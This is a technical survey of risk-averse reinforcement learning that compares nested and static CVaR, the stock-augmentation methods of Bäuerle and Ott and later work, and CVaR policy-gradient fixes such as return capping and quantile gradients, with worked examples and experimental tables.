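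The same paper rules out a single policy that is optimal for every starting α, which was one of the method's main attractions. In its example, the agent reaches a state with a current level of 0.5 whether it started at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, but each starting level has a different optimal action there. A policy that depends only on the state and the current level would choose the same way in all three cases, so it can't be optimal for all of them. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

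### The case for nested risk and the case against it

Nested risk avoids these problems by changing the objective. Its Bellman operator is a contraction with factor γ, and for any α there is a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on the current state. An agent can therefore learn nested CVaR much as it learns a mean return.

The consistency of its plans is also useful in practice. In the lottery, the best static plan requires the agent to refuse a gamble worth 15.33 in favor of an alternative worth 10, both judged from that moment on at the same α. A person who can revise the plan halfway would be tempted to overrule it. In financial terms, Coache and Jaimungal interpret the nested score at any time as the charge the agent would accept in place of its remaining costs. This suits a trader who has to account for the risk of a position every day, not only when it closes.

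The main objection is that the resulting value is hard to interpret. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 is simply the average return over the worst tenth of episodes, and *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) uses the static version partly because it is often more intuitive. Nested CVaR at the same α is an average over the worst tenth of scores that are themselves averages over the worst tenth of later scores, and so on to the end of the task.

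Applying a risk measure at every step also tends to be far too cautious in long tasks, because it compounds the risk of poor outcomes at each step, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains. Suppose a robot makes ten moves and loses 1 on each with probability 0.1, independently. At α = 0.1, every move has a CVaR of −1, so the nested score is −10. That is the return when the robot loses on all ten moves, which happens on average once in ten billion episodes. The static CVaR, the average return in the worst tenth of episodes, is only −2.85.

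Nested CVaR can also exceed static CVaR, so it isn't a safe lower limit. The lottery plan that enters and gambles has a nested score of 8.44 but a static CVaR of 6.0. Lim and Malik likewise found that nested CVaR can be too optimistic in some cases and too conservative in others.

Both errors have the same source. CVaR is the expected return when an imaginary opponent makes outcomes as bad as possible, but can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. Static CVaR applies this limit once to the whole episode, while nested CVaR applies it anew at every step. Over ten moves at α = 0.1, the nested opponent can multiply the probability of a disastrous sequence by 10 at each move, which makes ten straight losses certain. In the lottery, the static opponent can double the probability of the 8 at the second decision by making that decision less likely to be reached, which keeps the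 combined factor within the limit of 1.33. The nested opponent can multiply the probability of the 8 by only 1.33, which leaves the 30 with a probability of one third.

### Tree search with nested CVaR

Nested risk fits naturally into planners that search forward from the current state. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) presents two such planners, CATSO and PATSO. Both build on Monte-Carlo tree search, the planning method used in the Go program AlphaGo. Monte-Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures, records the states and actions it has tried in a tree, and runs more simulations on the promising branches. CATSO and PATSO store a distribution of returns for each action, whereas standard versions such as UCT store only the average.

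For each action in the current state, the planner draws a random distribution that is plausible given the results so far, computes its CVaR, and adds a bonus that is larger for actions it has rarely tried. It takes the action with the highest total, simulates the next state, and repeats this until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree. A simple fixed policy finishes the simulation from there. Working backward through the actions it took in the tree, the planner then records the reward plus the discounted score of the next state as a new result for each action. That score is the average CVaR of the state's actions, weighted by how often the planner has tried each. As the planner settles on the best action, the average approaches that action's CVaR, so the tree computes nested CVaR.

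CATSO stores the results on a grid, like C51. PATSO keeps the results themselves in a list and merges the two closest when the list is full. An isolated result of −1000 would survive this merging because no other result is close to it. Trinh and colleagues proved that the error in the nested CVaR at the root of the tree shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations, so halving the error takes four times as many simulations. A grid adds an error proportional to its spacing divided by α. The proof covers a fixed grid and an unlimited list, but the experiments used a grid that expands during the search and a list of limited length.

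The experiments compared the planners with UCT and two variants of it on five small tasks, with α at 0.05 or 0.25. The table gives the static CVaR of the return and the average number of catastrophes in 200 test runs. The two UCT variants performed much like UCT.

| Task | UCT: CVaR | CATSO: CVaR | PATSO: CVaR | UCT: catastrophes | CATSO: catastrophes | PATSO: catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
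| Risky treasure | −10.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous vehicle | −31.7 | −31.4 | −28.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Risky shortcut | −14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting game | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded maze | −0.132 | −0.042 | −0.039 | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

PATSO had fewer catastrophes than UCT on all five tasks, and CATSO had fewer on four. The exception was the vehicle task, in which the agent plans a route and fast roads carry a small chance of a very large penalty. There, CATSO had slightly more catastrophes than UCT, and its advantage in CVaR was well within the variation between repetitions. PATSO chose much better routes than CATSO on this task, even though its estimate of the best nested CVaR was off by 5.1 and CATSO's by only 1.4.

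In the treasure task, a cautious agent can give up a large expected return. The safe choice returns 2, while the risky one returns 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise, a mean of 194. At α = 0.25, both new planners make the safe choice. Whether that is sensible depends on what the −10 represents.

Trinh and colleagues score the planners on static CVaR, although they acknowledge that their own target, nested CVaR, is different. The rival planners all maximise average returns, so the results show the value of keeping information about the tail but not whether nested CVaR is a better target than static CVaR. The tasks also last at most 32 steps, which limits how far the excess caution of nested CVaR can build up.

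## Optimising the risk of the whole episode

An agent that maximises CVaR separately in every state misses the best plan for the lottery, which is to enter and then take the sure 10. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott published a method that finds this plan. They rewrote static CVaR so that a planner can optimise it step by step, and they let the agent track what it has earned.

### A threshold in place of the tail

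The method starts from a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR at α = the maximum over b of b + (1/α) × E[min(return − b, 0)]

Here b is a threshold, and min(return − b, 0) is the shortfall, which is zero if the return reaches b and negative otherwise. (Its mean is not the "expected shortfall" of finance.) Raising b slightly raises the first term by the same amount, but lowers the second by 1/α times that amount in every episode whose return is below b. The two effects cancel on average when a fraction α of episodes have returns below b, so the best threshold is the VaR.

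For a fixed threshold, the agent only has to maximise a mean. The best threshold depends on the policy, but both are chosen by maximising, so a planner can choose them in either order. The two choices in the method that carries a risk level along cannot be swapped in this way.

The table gives the value of the formula for the lottery, with α = 0.75.

| Threshold | Take the 6.3 | Enter, then take the 10 | Enter, then gamble |
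|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 6.30 | 5.43 | 5.43 |
| 8 | 5.73 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 5.07 | 6.67 | 6.00 |
| 20 | 1.73 | 3.33 | 6.00 |

The highest value in each column is that plan's static CVaR. The highest in the whole table is 6.67, at a threshold of 10.

### The stock

To know how far it still is from the threshold, the agent needs to remember its earnings. It carries a number c, called the stock, which starts at −b and changes after every reward r:

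c′ = (c + r)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps the stock on the same scale as future rewards. With γ = 0.9, an agent with a stock of −10 that earns 1 has a stock of −10 again. It still needs 9 on the scale used before the step, but later rewards are discounted by 0.9, so it must collect 10. After t steps, the stock plus the remaining return equals the sum of the starting stock and the whole return, divided by γᵗ. The agent can therefore maximise the mean of min(c + remaining return, 0) at any step, where c is its current stock.

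The lottery has no discounting, and the agent has earned nothing by the second decision, so a starting stock of −10 is still −10 at that point. Taking the 10 brings the stock to zero, with no shortfall. Gambling leaves it at −2 half the time, a mean shortfall of −1, so the agent takes the 10. From the start, the mean shortfall is −2.5 for entering and taking the 10, −3.0 for entering and gambling, and −3.7 for the sure 6.3. Entering and taking the 10 is therefore the best plan, with a CVaR of 10 − 2.5/0.75 = 6.67.

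With a stock of −30, the same policy would gamble at the second decision, because the mean shortfall is −11 for the gamble and −20 for the sure 10. An agent whose episode began at that decision would choose −30 as its starting stock.

Kreps had outlined a similar record for undiscounted problems in 1977. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the construction to static CVaR when the rewards come from human feedback.

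### Planning with whole distributions

Bäuerle and Ott's planner stores only the mean shortfall for each state and stock. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) store the whole return distribution and ask which other objectives this makes possible. They adapt two classic planning algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration. Each round of distributional value iteration computes every action's return distribution from the current distributions for the next states and stocks, then keeps the action for which stock plus return scores highest. Distributional policy iteration computes the complete return distributions of one policy, switches to the best-scoring action for each state and stock, and repeats. In a task of at most n steps, both find an optimal policy after n rounds.

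The objective must meet two conditions, and a third if the task has no fixed end:

- Indifference to mixtures: if one set of return distributions scores at least as high as another from every state and stock, it must still do so when the starting point is random. Each step of the environment leads to a random next state, so without this property an improvement later on could make the plan worse now.
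- Indifference to the discount: multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse the order of two distributions. The agent compares actions on the scale of the current step, which differs from the scale at the start by powers of γ.
- Lipschitz continuity: the score may change by at most a fixed multiple L of the Wasserstein distance. In an endless task, this ensures that improvements in every finite number of steps also hold in the limit.

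Ávila Pires and colleagues show what goes wrong without the last condition, Lipschitz continuity. Suppose the score is the probability that stock plus return exceeds zero, and the stock is zero. In one state, the agent can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. Discounting shrinks the eventual return as the agent waits, but the return stays above zero. Waiting one more step therefore always looks as good as collecting now, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting never collects anything. They proved that the first two conditions are necessary, but whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary remains open.

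The stock already records how much the agent has earned, so the conditions don't include the translation property that Marthe and colleagues needed. An agent with a stock can therefore optimise more than the mean and the entropic measure. In a task with a fixed length and no discounting, it can optimise the mean of any function of the return, such as the square root.

CVaR still can't be the planner's objective, because it is not indifferent to mixtures. The planner must instead use the mean shortfall and deal with the threshold separately. Every objective that is both Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures is the mean of some function of the return. For tasks of fixed length, the paper gives one objective that is not such a mean. This objective scores 1 if a negative return is impossible and 0 otherwise, and no reward signal can express it, even with a stock. It would suit a designer who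 regards every loss as equally unacceptable, but an agent can't verify from experience alone that a loss is impossible.

### Finding the starting stock

The planner solves the problem for every stock, and a search then picks the starting stock that maximises the threshold formula. Only this search uses the risk level α, so one policy can serve every α. Godbout and Durand showed that a policy that depends on a risk level instead of a stock cannot do this.

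Ávila Pires and colleagues search a grid of starting stocks with spacing ε. By their theorem, if the policy's mean shortfall is within ε of the best from every state and stock, the resulting CVaR is within 4ε of the best. This bound appears to lack a factor of 1/α. In the robot example, a policy that always takes the shortcut has a mean shortfall at most 1 worse than the best policy's, whatever its stock, so the theorem would allow a CVaR gap of at most 4. Yet at α = 0.01 its CVaR is −100, against −2 for the detour, a gap of 98. The threshold formula divides the mean shortfall by α, so a small error in the shortfall can become a large error in CVaR.

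The designer also has to choose the range of the grid. A suitable range always exists, but the paper leaves the designer to determine its size case by case.

### The DηN agent

Ávila Pires and colleagues modified QR-DQN to test these ideas with a neural network. Their agent, DηN (pronounced "din"), takes the stock as an extra input. For each action, it adds the stock to every estimated quantile, applies the chosen function, such as min(x, 0), to each sum, and averages the results. It then picks the action with the highest average.

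One test used a 4-by-4 grid with a safe exit that gave a reward of 1 and a risky exit that gave 3. The cells around the risky exit gave a reward of −2 half the time. The same trained agent went to the safe exit when α was low and increasingly to the risky one as α rose. In some episodes, however, it collected nothing, which is a bad outcome at any α. If the agent's estimates show every action reaching the threshold, all the actions have a mean shortfall of zero and the agent picks one at random. When errors in the estimates caused this, the agent wandered, and the division by γ pushed its negative stock further below zero at every step until no reward could make up the difference.

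In another grid, the agent had to finish quickly while keeping a second reward above a limit, with a penalty of 50 or 500 for each unit below it. The best behaviour should hardly depend on the size of the penalty. But with a limit of 0, where 5 steps are enough, the average episode lengthened from 5.9 to 12.1 steps when the penalty rose from 50 to 500. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the larger penalty amplified small errors in the estimated shortfall. An objective that combines the mean with CVaR at a small α has the same weakness, since it multiplies shortfalls by 1/α.

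In the Atari game Pong, the agent's goal was to achieve a particular discounted score instead of the highest one. The objective used the function −|x|, and the starting stock was minus the desired score.

| Desired score | Average score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.23 |
| −2 | −2.06 |
| −4 | −3.97 |

The agent came close except at 4, where Ávila Pires and colleagues think it had too little useful data. The experiment shows that a network can learn to use the stock, but it does not test caution. The researchers also had to shorten episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. With γ = 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point scored after one minute changes the discounted total by only 0.07, so late play has almost no effect on the objective.

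Training needed data with many different stocks, and in Pong, starting each episode with a random stock did not provide enough variety. Before each update, the researchers rewrote the recorded stocks as if the episode had begun with a different one. The game does not depend on the stock, so the rewritten records are as valid as the originals. Without this step, the researchers could not reproduce the results.

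### Mixtures of CVaRs

Optimising a spectral risk measure, a mixture of CVaRs at several levels, requires a threshold for each level. The agent then maximises the mean of h(total return), where h is a concave function whose slope changes at each threshold. Searching over all combinations of thresholds would take far too much computation.

In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku instead alternate between two steps. First, they hold h fixed and train the agent to maximise the mean of h. Then they take the quantiles of the return from the agent's predictions for the starting state and use them as the new thresholds. The agent also tracks the discounted reward so far and the current discount. The objective cannot get worse from one round to the next, but the method guarantees only a lower bound on the best achievable value.

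The lottery shows how the alternation can get stuck. Suppose the agent first plans to take the 6.3. The quantile of its return is 6.3, so that becomes the threshold. At that threshold, taking the 6.3 is again the best plan, as the first row of the lottery table shows, so the alternation stops and never finds the 6.67. A search over all starting stocks would avoid this problem.

The experiments compared this method with an agent that applies CVaR at every step. In a trading task at α = 0.5, the new method had a CVaR of 0.27, against 0.14 for the step-by-step agent. At α = 0.2, the step-by-step agent had a slightly better CVaR, −0.17 against −0.21, but a lower mean, 0.40 against 0.56. In a game of landing a spacecraft in wind, the new method did better at both levels. Its result at α = 0.2 was −13.5 against −18.8, but that difference is well within the variation between training runs, which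 had standard deviations of 15 and 32. Step-by-step CVaR is certainly flawed in theory, but how much the flaw affected results varied a lot between these tasks.

The method chooses from a list of actions, so it can't control a robot that must set continuous forces. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) adds a separate network, the actor, that outputs the action. The critic learns the return distribution, and the actor learns to raise the mean of h. The paper builds this on two standard algorithms, TD3, which has a deterministic policy, and a basic actor-critic method (AC), which has a stochastic one.

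The table gives CVaR at α = 0.2 on three simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100. Each cell shows the change from the ordinary version of an algorithm to its risk-averse version. All the risk-averse agents used a mixture of 20% mean and 80% CVaR. DSAC is the quantile-based agent by Ma and colleagues.

| Robot | TD3, whole episode | AC, whole episode | DSAC, every step |
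|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 76 → 93 | 40 → 89 | 68 → 70 |
| Hopper | 95 → 99 | 105 → 97 | 53 → 47 |
| Walker2D | 67 → 94 | 85 → 85 | 31 → 27 |

The whole-episode versions scored far above the step-by-step one, but much of that gap already existed between the ordinary versions. The changes within each column are a fairer test, and they favour whole-episode risk, though not in every case. The risks tested were also common, such as a 10% chance of a penalty at each step when HalfCheetah runs too fast.

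In a simulated HIV treatment task with α = 0.1, the TD3 version reached a CVaR of 54, compared with 31 for step-by-step DSAC and 16 for the AC version. Moghimi and Ku suggest that a policy's randomness can itself make an agent less cautious.

Moghimi and Ku also trained agents from recorded data alone. In one test, an agent divided money among a US stock fund, gold and cash, using prices from 2005 to 2024, with the last fifth kept for testing. Training purely for CVaR raised the normalised CVaR on the test period from 0.8 to 33 but lowered the mean from 100 to 87. The CVaR also had a standard deviation of 41 between training runs, and the largest fall in the portfolio's value stayed at about 24%. Adding 20% weight on the mean gave a CVaR of 31 with a standard deviation of 16, and cut the largest fall to 15%. On recorded data for Hopper, the risk-averse TD3 agent did worse than the ordinary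 one, with a CVaR of 43 against 57. Their explanation is that estimates of the lowest quantiles are noisy because they rest on few samples.

### A reward at every step

In Bäuerle and Ott's formulation, the agent receives no reward until the episode ends, when it receives the shortfall, so it gets little guidance on which actions helped. In tasks that never end, the updates can also fail to find the correct values. Each update replaces the value of a state and stock with γ times the value of the next state and stock, and adds no reward. If the initial estimates are bounded, as they are in a typical learning program, repeated updates shrink them all to zero. The correct values satisfy the same equation, but they grow without limit as the stock becomes more negative, so the updates never reach them from a bounded start.

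*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* solves both problems by giving the agent a new reward after each step:

min(c + r, 0) − min(c, 0)

This is the change that the real reward r makes to the current shortfall. A reward of 5 counts in full at a stock of −10, but counts as 0 at a stock of 3 because the agent is already above the threshold. A loss of 1000 at a stock of 2 counts as −998. The discounted sum of these rewards is the final shortfall minus the starting shortfall, so the best policy is unchanged. The values are now bounded, and the Bellman update is a contraction with factor γ from any bounded starting point. Ávila Pires and colleagues give a general formula for turning such objectives into rewards, which produces this reward for the shortfall.

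With this reward, an agent that learns only expected returns can optimise static CVaR, as long as its state includes the stock. A return distribution is still useful for evaluating one policy under several objectives, or for computing new thresholds from the predicted quantiles, as Moghimi and Ku do.

The stock remains a continuous variable, so the 2026 paper rounds it to a grid. Rounding down gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding up gives an upper bound. Each is off by at most

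γ × spacing / ((1 − γ) × α)

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, this bound is 9,900 times the grid spacing. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, the stock can range from −100 to 100, so guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would take about two million grid points for every state. The actual error can be much smaller than the bound.

The agent needs less experience than the size of the grid suggests, because the reward determines how every stock would have changed, so one recorded step can update all the grid points. The paper tested this on a map where a robot loses 1 per move and 10 in a crater, and sometimes moves in an unintended direction. With 5,000 stock levels, a single training run produced policies for every α. At small α, these policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy and entered fewer craters. The learned policies matched those from exact planning except at α between about 0.5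 and 0.6, where the best route switches from a short corridor to a longer, safer path. The method has so far run only on small tasks with a table of values, not with a neural network.

### Caution that depends on past earnings

An agent with a stock can behave differently in the same state in different episodes, and Moghimi and Ku show how to measure this. At any moment, the agent acts as if it were maximising CVaR at a new level, roughly the probability that its final return will fall below its original threshold. In one trading episode, the level started at 0.5, fell to 0.17 after an early profit, later rose as high as 0.82, and was 0 at the end, when the earnings had passed the threshold. A supervisor can compute this level from the learned distributions without further training.

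A profit thus tends to make the agent more cautious. In their second paper, Moghimi and Ku concede that this may seem unintuitive, but defend it as the way to respect a limit on bad outcomes for the whole episode. An agent just above its threshold could fall below it if it takes a loss, so caution is sensible for a fund that must meet a fixed payment at the end of the year.

It is harder to accept that an agent stops being cautious once it is so far below its threshold that it can't recover. Its shortfall is then its total, so it maximises the mean. Suppose the robot starts with a stock of 2, the best choice for α = 0.01. At the fork it takes the detour, which has no shortfall, while the shortcut has a mean shortfall of about −1. Now suppose an unrelated accident on the way to the fork reduces its stock by 1000, to −998. The mean shortfall is then −999 for the shortcut and −1000 for the detour,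 so the robot takes the shortcut.

If the 1000 is money, this is reasonable, because the episode is already in the worst 1% and only the average within that group still matters. If the 1000 stands for an injured person, the robot has become less careful about the next person because it has already hurt one. A spectral measure with more thresholds can keep the agent cautious over a wider range of totals, but the agent is risk-neutral again below the lowest threshold. A designer who wants the agent to be equally careful after every accident could use nested CVaR, which is too cautious in long tasks, or the entropic measure, under which past rewards do not affect the choice.

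## Learning a cautious policy from the few worst episodes

An agent can also become cautious without a critic that predicts returns. It can use a policy gradient method, which adjusts the parameters of the policy, usually a neural network, in the direction that raises the objective fastest. The agent runs a batch of episodes, keeps the fraction α with the lowest returns, and makes the actions in them less likely. This optimises static CVaR directly because it uses the returns of whole episodes, and there is no grid or list of quantiles that could miss a disastrous return. The main weakness is that the agent learns only from the episodes it keeps, which are a small part of its experience.

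### The gradient of CVaR

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the formula behind this method. Let f(x) be the probability density of the return and v its VaR at level α. By definition,

α = the integral of f(x) up to v

α × CVaR = the integral of x f(x) up to v

A small change in a policy parameter changes both f and v. If a prime marks the rate of change, then

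0 = the integral of f′(x) up to v, plus v′ f(v)

α × CVaR′ = the integral of x f′(x) up to v, plus v v′ f(v)

Subtracting v times the first line from the second removes v′, which would be hard to estimate:

CVaR′ = (1/α) × the integral of (x − v) f′(x) up to v

Since f′ is f times the rate of change of log f, this is a mean over the worst returns, which an agent can estimate from samples. In the general version, the log probability of the whole episode replaces log f. That log probability is a sum of log π(a|s) over the steps, plus terms for the environment that don't depend on the policy and so drop out. With N episodes, the estimate is

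gradient ≈ (1/(αN)) × the sum over the worst αN episodes of (return − v) × the sum over steps of ∇log π(a|s)

Here ∇ is the vector of rates of change for all the parameters, and moving the parameters along ∇log π(a|s) increases the probability of action a in state s. The factor (return − v) is never positive for the worst episodes, so each update makes their actions less likely, in proportion to how far the return fell below the VaR.

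Subtracting any constant from the returns doesn't change the average update of an ordinary policy gradient, but for CVaR the constant has to be the VaR. If all returns were between 10 and 20, for example, every return in the formula would be positive without the subtraction, and the agent would make the actions of its worst episodes more likely.

The agent estimates the VaR from the same batch, which biases the gradient, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues proved that training converges to a local optimum if the batches slowly grow. In a test on Tetris with α = 0.05, their agent had a higher CVaR but a lower average score. It avoided building deep gaps in the stack, which can let a player clear several lines at once but bring the stack closer to the top. Their proof assumes a continuous return distribution. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar,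 Chow and colleagues, 2015) gave a shorter proof that also covers distributions with jumps, and extended the method to every coherent risk measure.

### Wasted episodes and ignored successes

At α = 0.05, the 950 best of every 1,000 episodes contribute nothing to the update. The return of the 50th-worst episode is the VaR estimate, so that episode's factor is zero too, which leaves at most 49 episodes to learn from.

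A local optimum can also be far from the best policy. Suppose α is 0.05 and the robot takes the shortcut with probability p and the detour otherwise. The CVaR is −2 at p = 0, falls to about −21 at p = 0.95, and then rises to −20 at p = 1. An agent that starts with p above 0.95 therefore learns to take the shortcut every time, even with an exact gradient. Most shortcuts return 0, so when detours make up less than 5% of episodes, their return of −2 puts them among the worst 5%. The update then makes the safe detour even rarer.

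In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) described a related fault that they call blindness to success. In their guarded maze, the agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points, and earns 16 at the goal. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard imposes a penalty that averages 32 points. This path has a higher mean return than the longer path around the zone, but a lower CVaR at α = 0.05.

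The standard method never learned the long path. The agent took it in up to half of the training episodes, but none of those were among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the worst 5% in most batches consisted entirely of episodes in which the agent wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the goal. These episodes all returned −32, so the VaR was also −32, every factor in the formula was zero, and learning stopped.

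A larger batch doesn't help. Suppose a fraction β of the policy's episodes, larger than α, share the same lowest return. Greenberg and colleagues proved that the probability of any useful signal within n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. The bound falls as the batch size N grows, because the worst 5% of a larger batch is less likely to include a better episode by luck.

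One way to avoid discarding episodes is to choose a different risk measure. Vijayan and Prashanth derived a gradient for distortion measures with smooth weights, which can be estimated from every episode. The estimate's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/m for m episodes. The method doesn't cover CVaR, because CVaR's weight drops abruptly to zero at level α.

### Tightening α and sampling harder conditions

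Greenberg and colleagues combined two fixes. The first starts training at α = 1, where the agent is risk-neutral and learns from all episodes, and gradually lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. Used alone, this schedule led the agent to take the short path. By the time α was low enough for the guard to count against the short path, the agent had stopped trying the long path and could not learn it. The robot would fail in the same way, because risk-neutral training would teach it to take the shortcut nearly always, and at α = 0.05 it would be unable to switch back to the detour.

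The second repair makes difficult conditions more common during training. In the maze, a sampler controls the probability of a guard and the average payment. After each batch, it shifts these settings towards the conditions in the episodes with low returns. A fifth of the episodes still use the original settings, in case other conditions become dangerous as the policy changes. To correct for the oversampling, the agent multiplies each episode's contribution by an importance weight, which is the probability of its conditions under the original settings divided by their probability under the new ones. If the sampler could draw only from the true worst fraction α of episodes, the variance of the gradient would fall to at most α times its original value.

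In the maze, only the combination of both repairs learned the long path. Greenberg and colleagues explain that gradual tightening lets the agent see good strategies, while the sampler keeps it cautious. However, exact importance weights would cancel the oversampling on average, and the early updates would still favour the short path. The researchers limited the weights to between 0.2 and 5 for numerical stability, so the weights were not exact, and this may account for some of the caution. If a sampler raised the probability of the robot's wreck from 0.001 to 0.1, the correct weight would be 0.01. A weight of 0.2 would make the shortcut's mean return look like −20 in the oversampled episodes, so even a risk-neutral update would favour the detour. This bias can help training, but the agent then no longer optimises CVaR at the α the designer chose.

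In a game where the agent follows an erratic driver, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines, with α = 0.01. The method needs a simulator, or another way of collecting data, whose conditions the designer can control.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, started from the observation that many tasks call for caution in only a few states. A driver on an empty highway can simply follow the road. Their policy is

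π(a|s) = w(s) × π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) × πⁿ(a|s)

The risk-neutral part πⁿ learns from all stored episodes. The CVaR gradient trains only the adjustable part π′ and the weight w(s), which lies between 0 and 1. In a maze where the safe and risky routes differ mainly at the start, the agent learned to give π′ a high weight only near the start. The risk-neutral part also brings the agent to the goal early in training, so the worst episodes no longer all have the same return. The method suits tasks in which the cautious and risk-neutral policies mostly agree. In later tests, it was much less useful where they conflict.

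### Capping returns

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode but replace any return above a cap C with C. The agent then maximises the mean of min(return, C), as an ordinary risk-neutral agent would. If C is the VaR of the best policy, the policy that maximises this mean also has the highest CVaR. For any policy,

mean of min(return, C) ≤ α × CVaR + (1 − α) × C

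because capping cannot raise the worst fraction α of returns, and no other return can count for more than C. The best policy reaches this bound exactly, so a policy with a lower CVaR cannot match it. The objective is the same as the mean shortfall in Bäuerle and Ott's method, apart from a constant, and the agent likewise needs the reward collected so far as part of its state.

When returns are capped at −2, the robot's detour still scores −2, but a successful shortcut also scores −2, and the shortcut's mean return is about −3. The gradient then points towards the detour even if the robot almost always takes the shortcut, so the local optimum at p = 1 disappears.

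The designer doesn't know the right cap in advance. Mead and colleagues start the cap at a minimum, move it part of the way towards the current policy's VaR after each update, and never let it fall below that minimum. Any policy's CVaR is a safe minimum, because it cannot exceed the best policy's VaR. The rule can still raise the cap too far. If a robot nearly always takes the shortcut, its VaR is 0, so the rule moves the cap towards 0. Once the cap is above about −1, the shortcut scores better again.

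The experiments compared capping with the original CVaR gradient and a version built on PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

| Task | α | Return capping | CVaR with PPO | Original CVaR gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six bets, each won with probability 0.8 | 0.2 | Highest CVaR | Lower CVaR | Learns to bet almost nothing |
| Driving across a road network | 0.05 | Learns the task | Similar, but 2 of 8 runs never reach the goal | Much slower |
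| Guarded maze | 0.05 | Safe route in 6 of 6 runs | Safe route in 2 of 6 runs | Never reaches the goal |
| Landing a spacecraft | 0.2 | Lands on the safe side | Same side, but too conservative | No successful policy |

In a simpler version of the maze, the PPO version also found the safe route every time, but capping needed about half as many steps. In the landing task, one side offered an extra reward of 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The mixture policy landed there, like a risk-neutral agent.

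The minimum cap had a large effect in both mazes. Setting it to the value in the proof, the VaR of the best policy, gave the worst results because the agent settled on the short path before finding the long one. Lower minimums worked better because all routes that reached the cap counted as equally good, so the agent kept exploring. In the landing task, a low minimum did not work consistently, so the researchers instead used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train.

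### Adding quantile gradients

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, bring back a learned return distribution to help the policy gradient. CVaR is the mean of the quantiles below level α, so they write the objective as

(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × the mean of VaR at β, with β drawn evenly between 0 and α

Both terms are the same quantity, so the weight ω, between 0 and 1, does not change which policy is best. It does change how the agent learns, because VaR has a Bellman equation and the agent can improve it using every step of every episode.

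A critic like QR-DQN's learns the quantiles of the return from each state. For each episode, the agent draws a starting level β and looks up the corresponding quantile, which becomes its target. After each reward r, the remaining target is (target − r)/γ, and the agent finds the level at which the next state's quantile reaches it. In the simplest version, an action's score at level β is

β − the probability that the reward plus the discounted next return falls below the current quantile

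Returns after a good action fall below the quantile with probability less than β, so the action's score is positive and the agent makes it more likely. The agent can therefore learn from successful episodes. Like QR-DQN's simplest update, this score ignores how far returns fall below the quantile, so only the CVaR term accounts for the difference between losing 10 and losing 1000.

Luo and Delage ran ten training runs per method on three tasks, with only 20 episodes per update. In a maze with α = 0.1, the original CVaR gradient could use at most one episode per update, and it failed, while the new method quickly settled on the safe route. Return capping earned high returns but did not find the safe route in every run. In a landing task with α = 0.2, only the new method landed on the safe side nearly every time. In a pole-balancing task, the new method was cautious and earned a high return,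 while the original gradient was cautious but slow to learn.

The comparison may understate what return capping can do. In the maze, Luo and Delage used the best policy's VaR as the cap, which was the worst setting in Mead and colleagues' mazes. To make the comparison more even, they also removed PPO's correction for reusing episodes from every policy gradient method. It is not known whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start. If ω shrinks to zero during training, the method keeps the convergence guarantee of the ordinary CVaR gradient.

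### Compared with learned distributions

Greenberg and colleagues also trained QR-DQN agents on the guarded maze.

| Method | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Risk-neutral QR-DQN | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR only when tested | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in training and testing | −32 | −32 |
| Tightening α and sampling harder conditions | 2 | −7 |

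Learning the return distribution did not solve the problem. The QR-DQN agent that used CVaR throughout also judged actions by their lowest returns, so it ended with the same −32 as the plain CVaR gradient. The last method had the advantage of controlling the guard during training, so the table does not show that policy gradients are better in general.

The approaches differ in what they need and what they guarantee.

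| Approach | What it needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | Complete new episodes from the current policy | Local optimum of static CVaR |
| The same, with harder conditions | Control over the conditions as well | Local optimum, if the weights are exact |
| Return distribution, highest CVaR in each state | Single steps, which can be old | None for static or nested CVaR |
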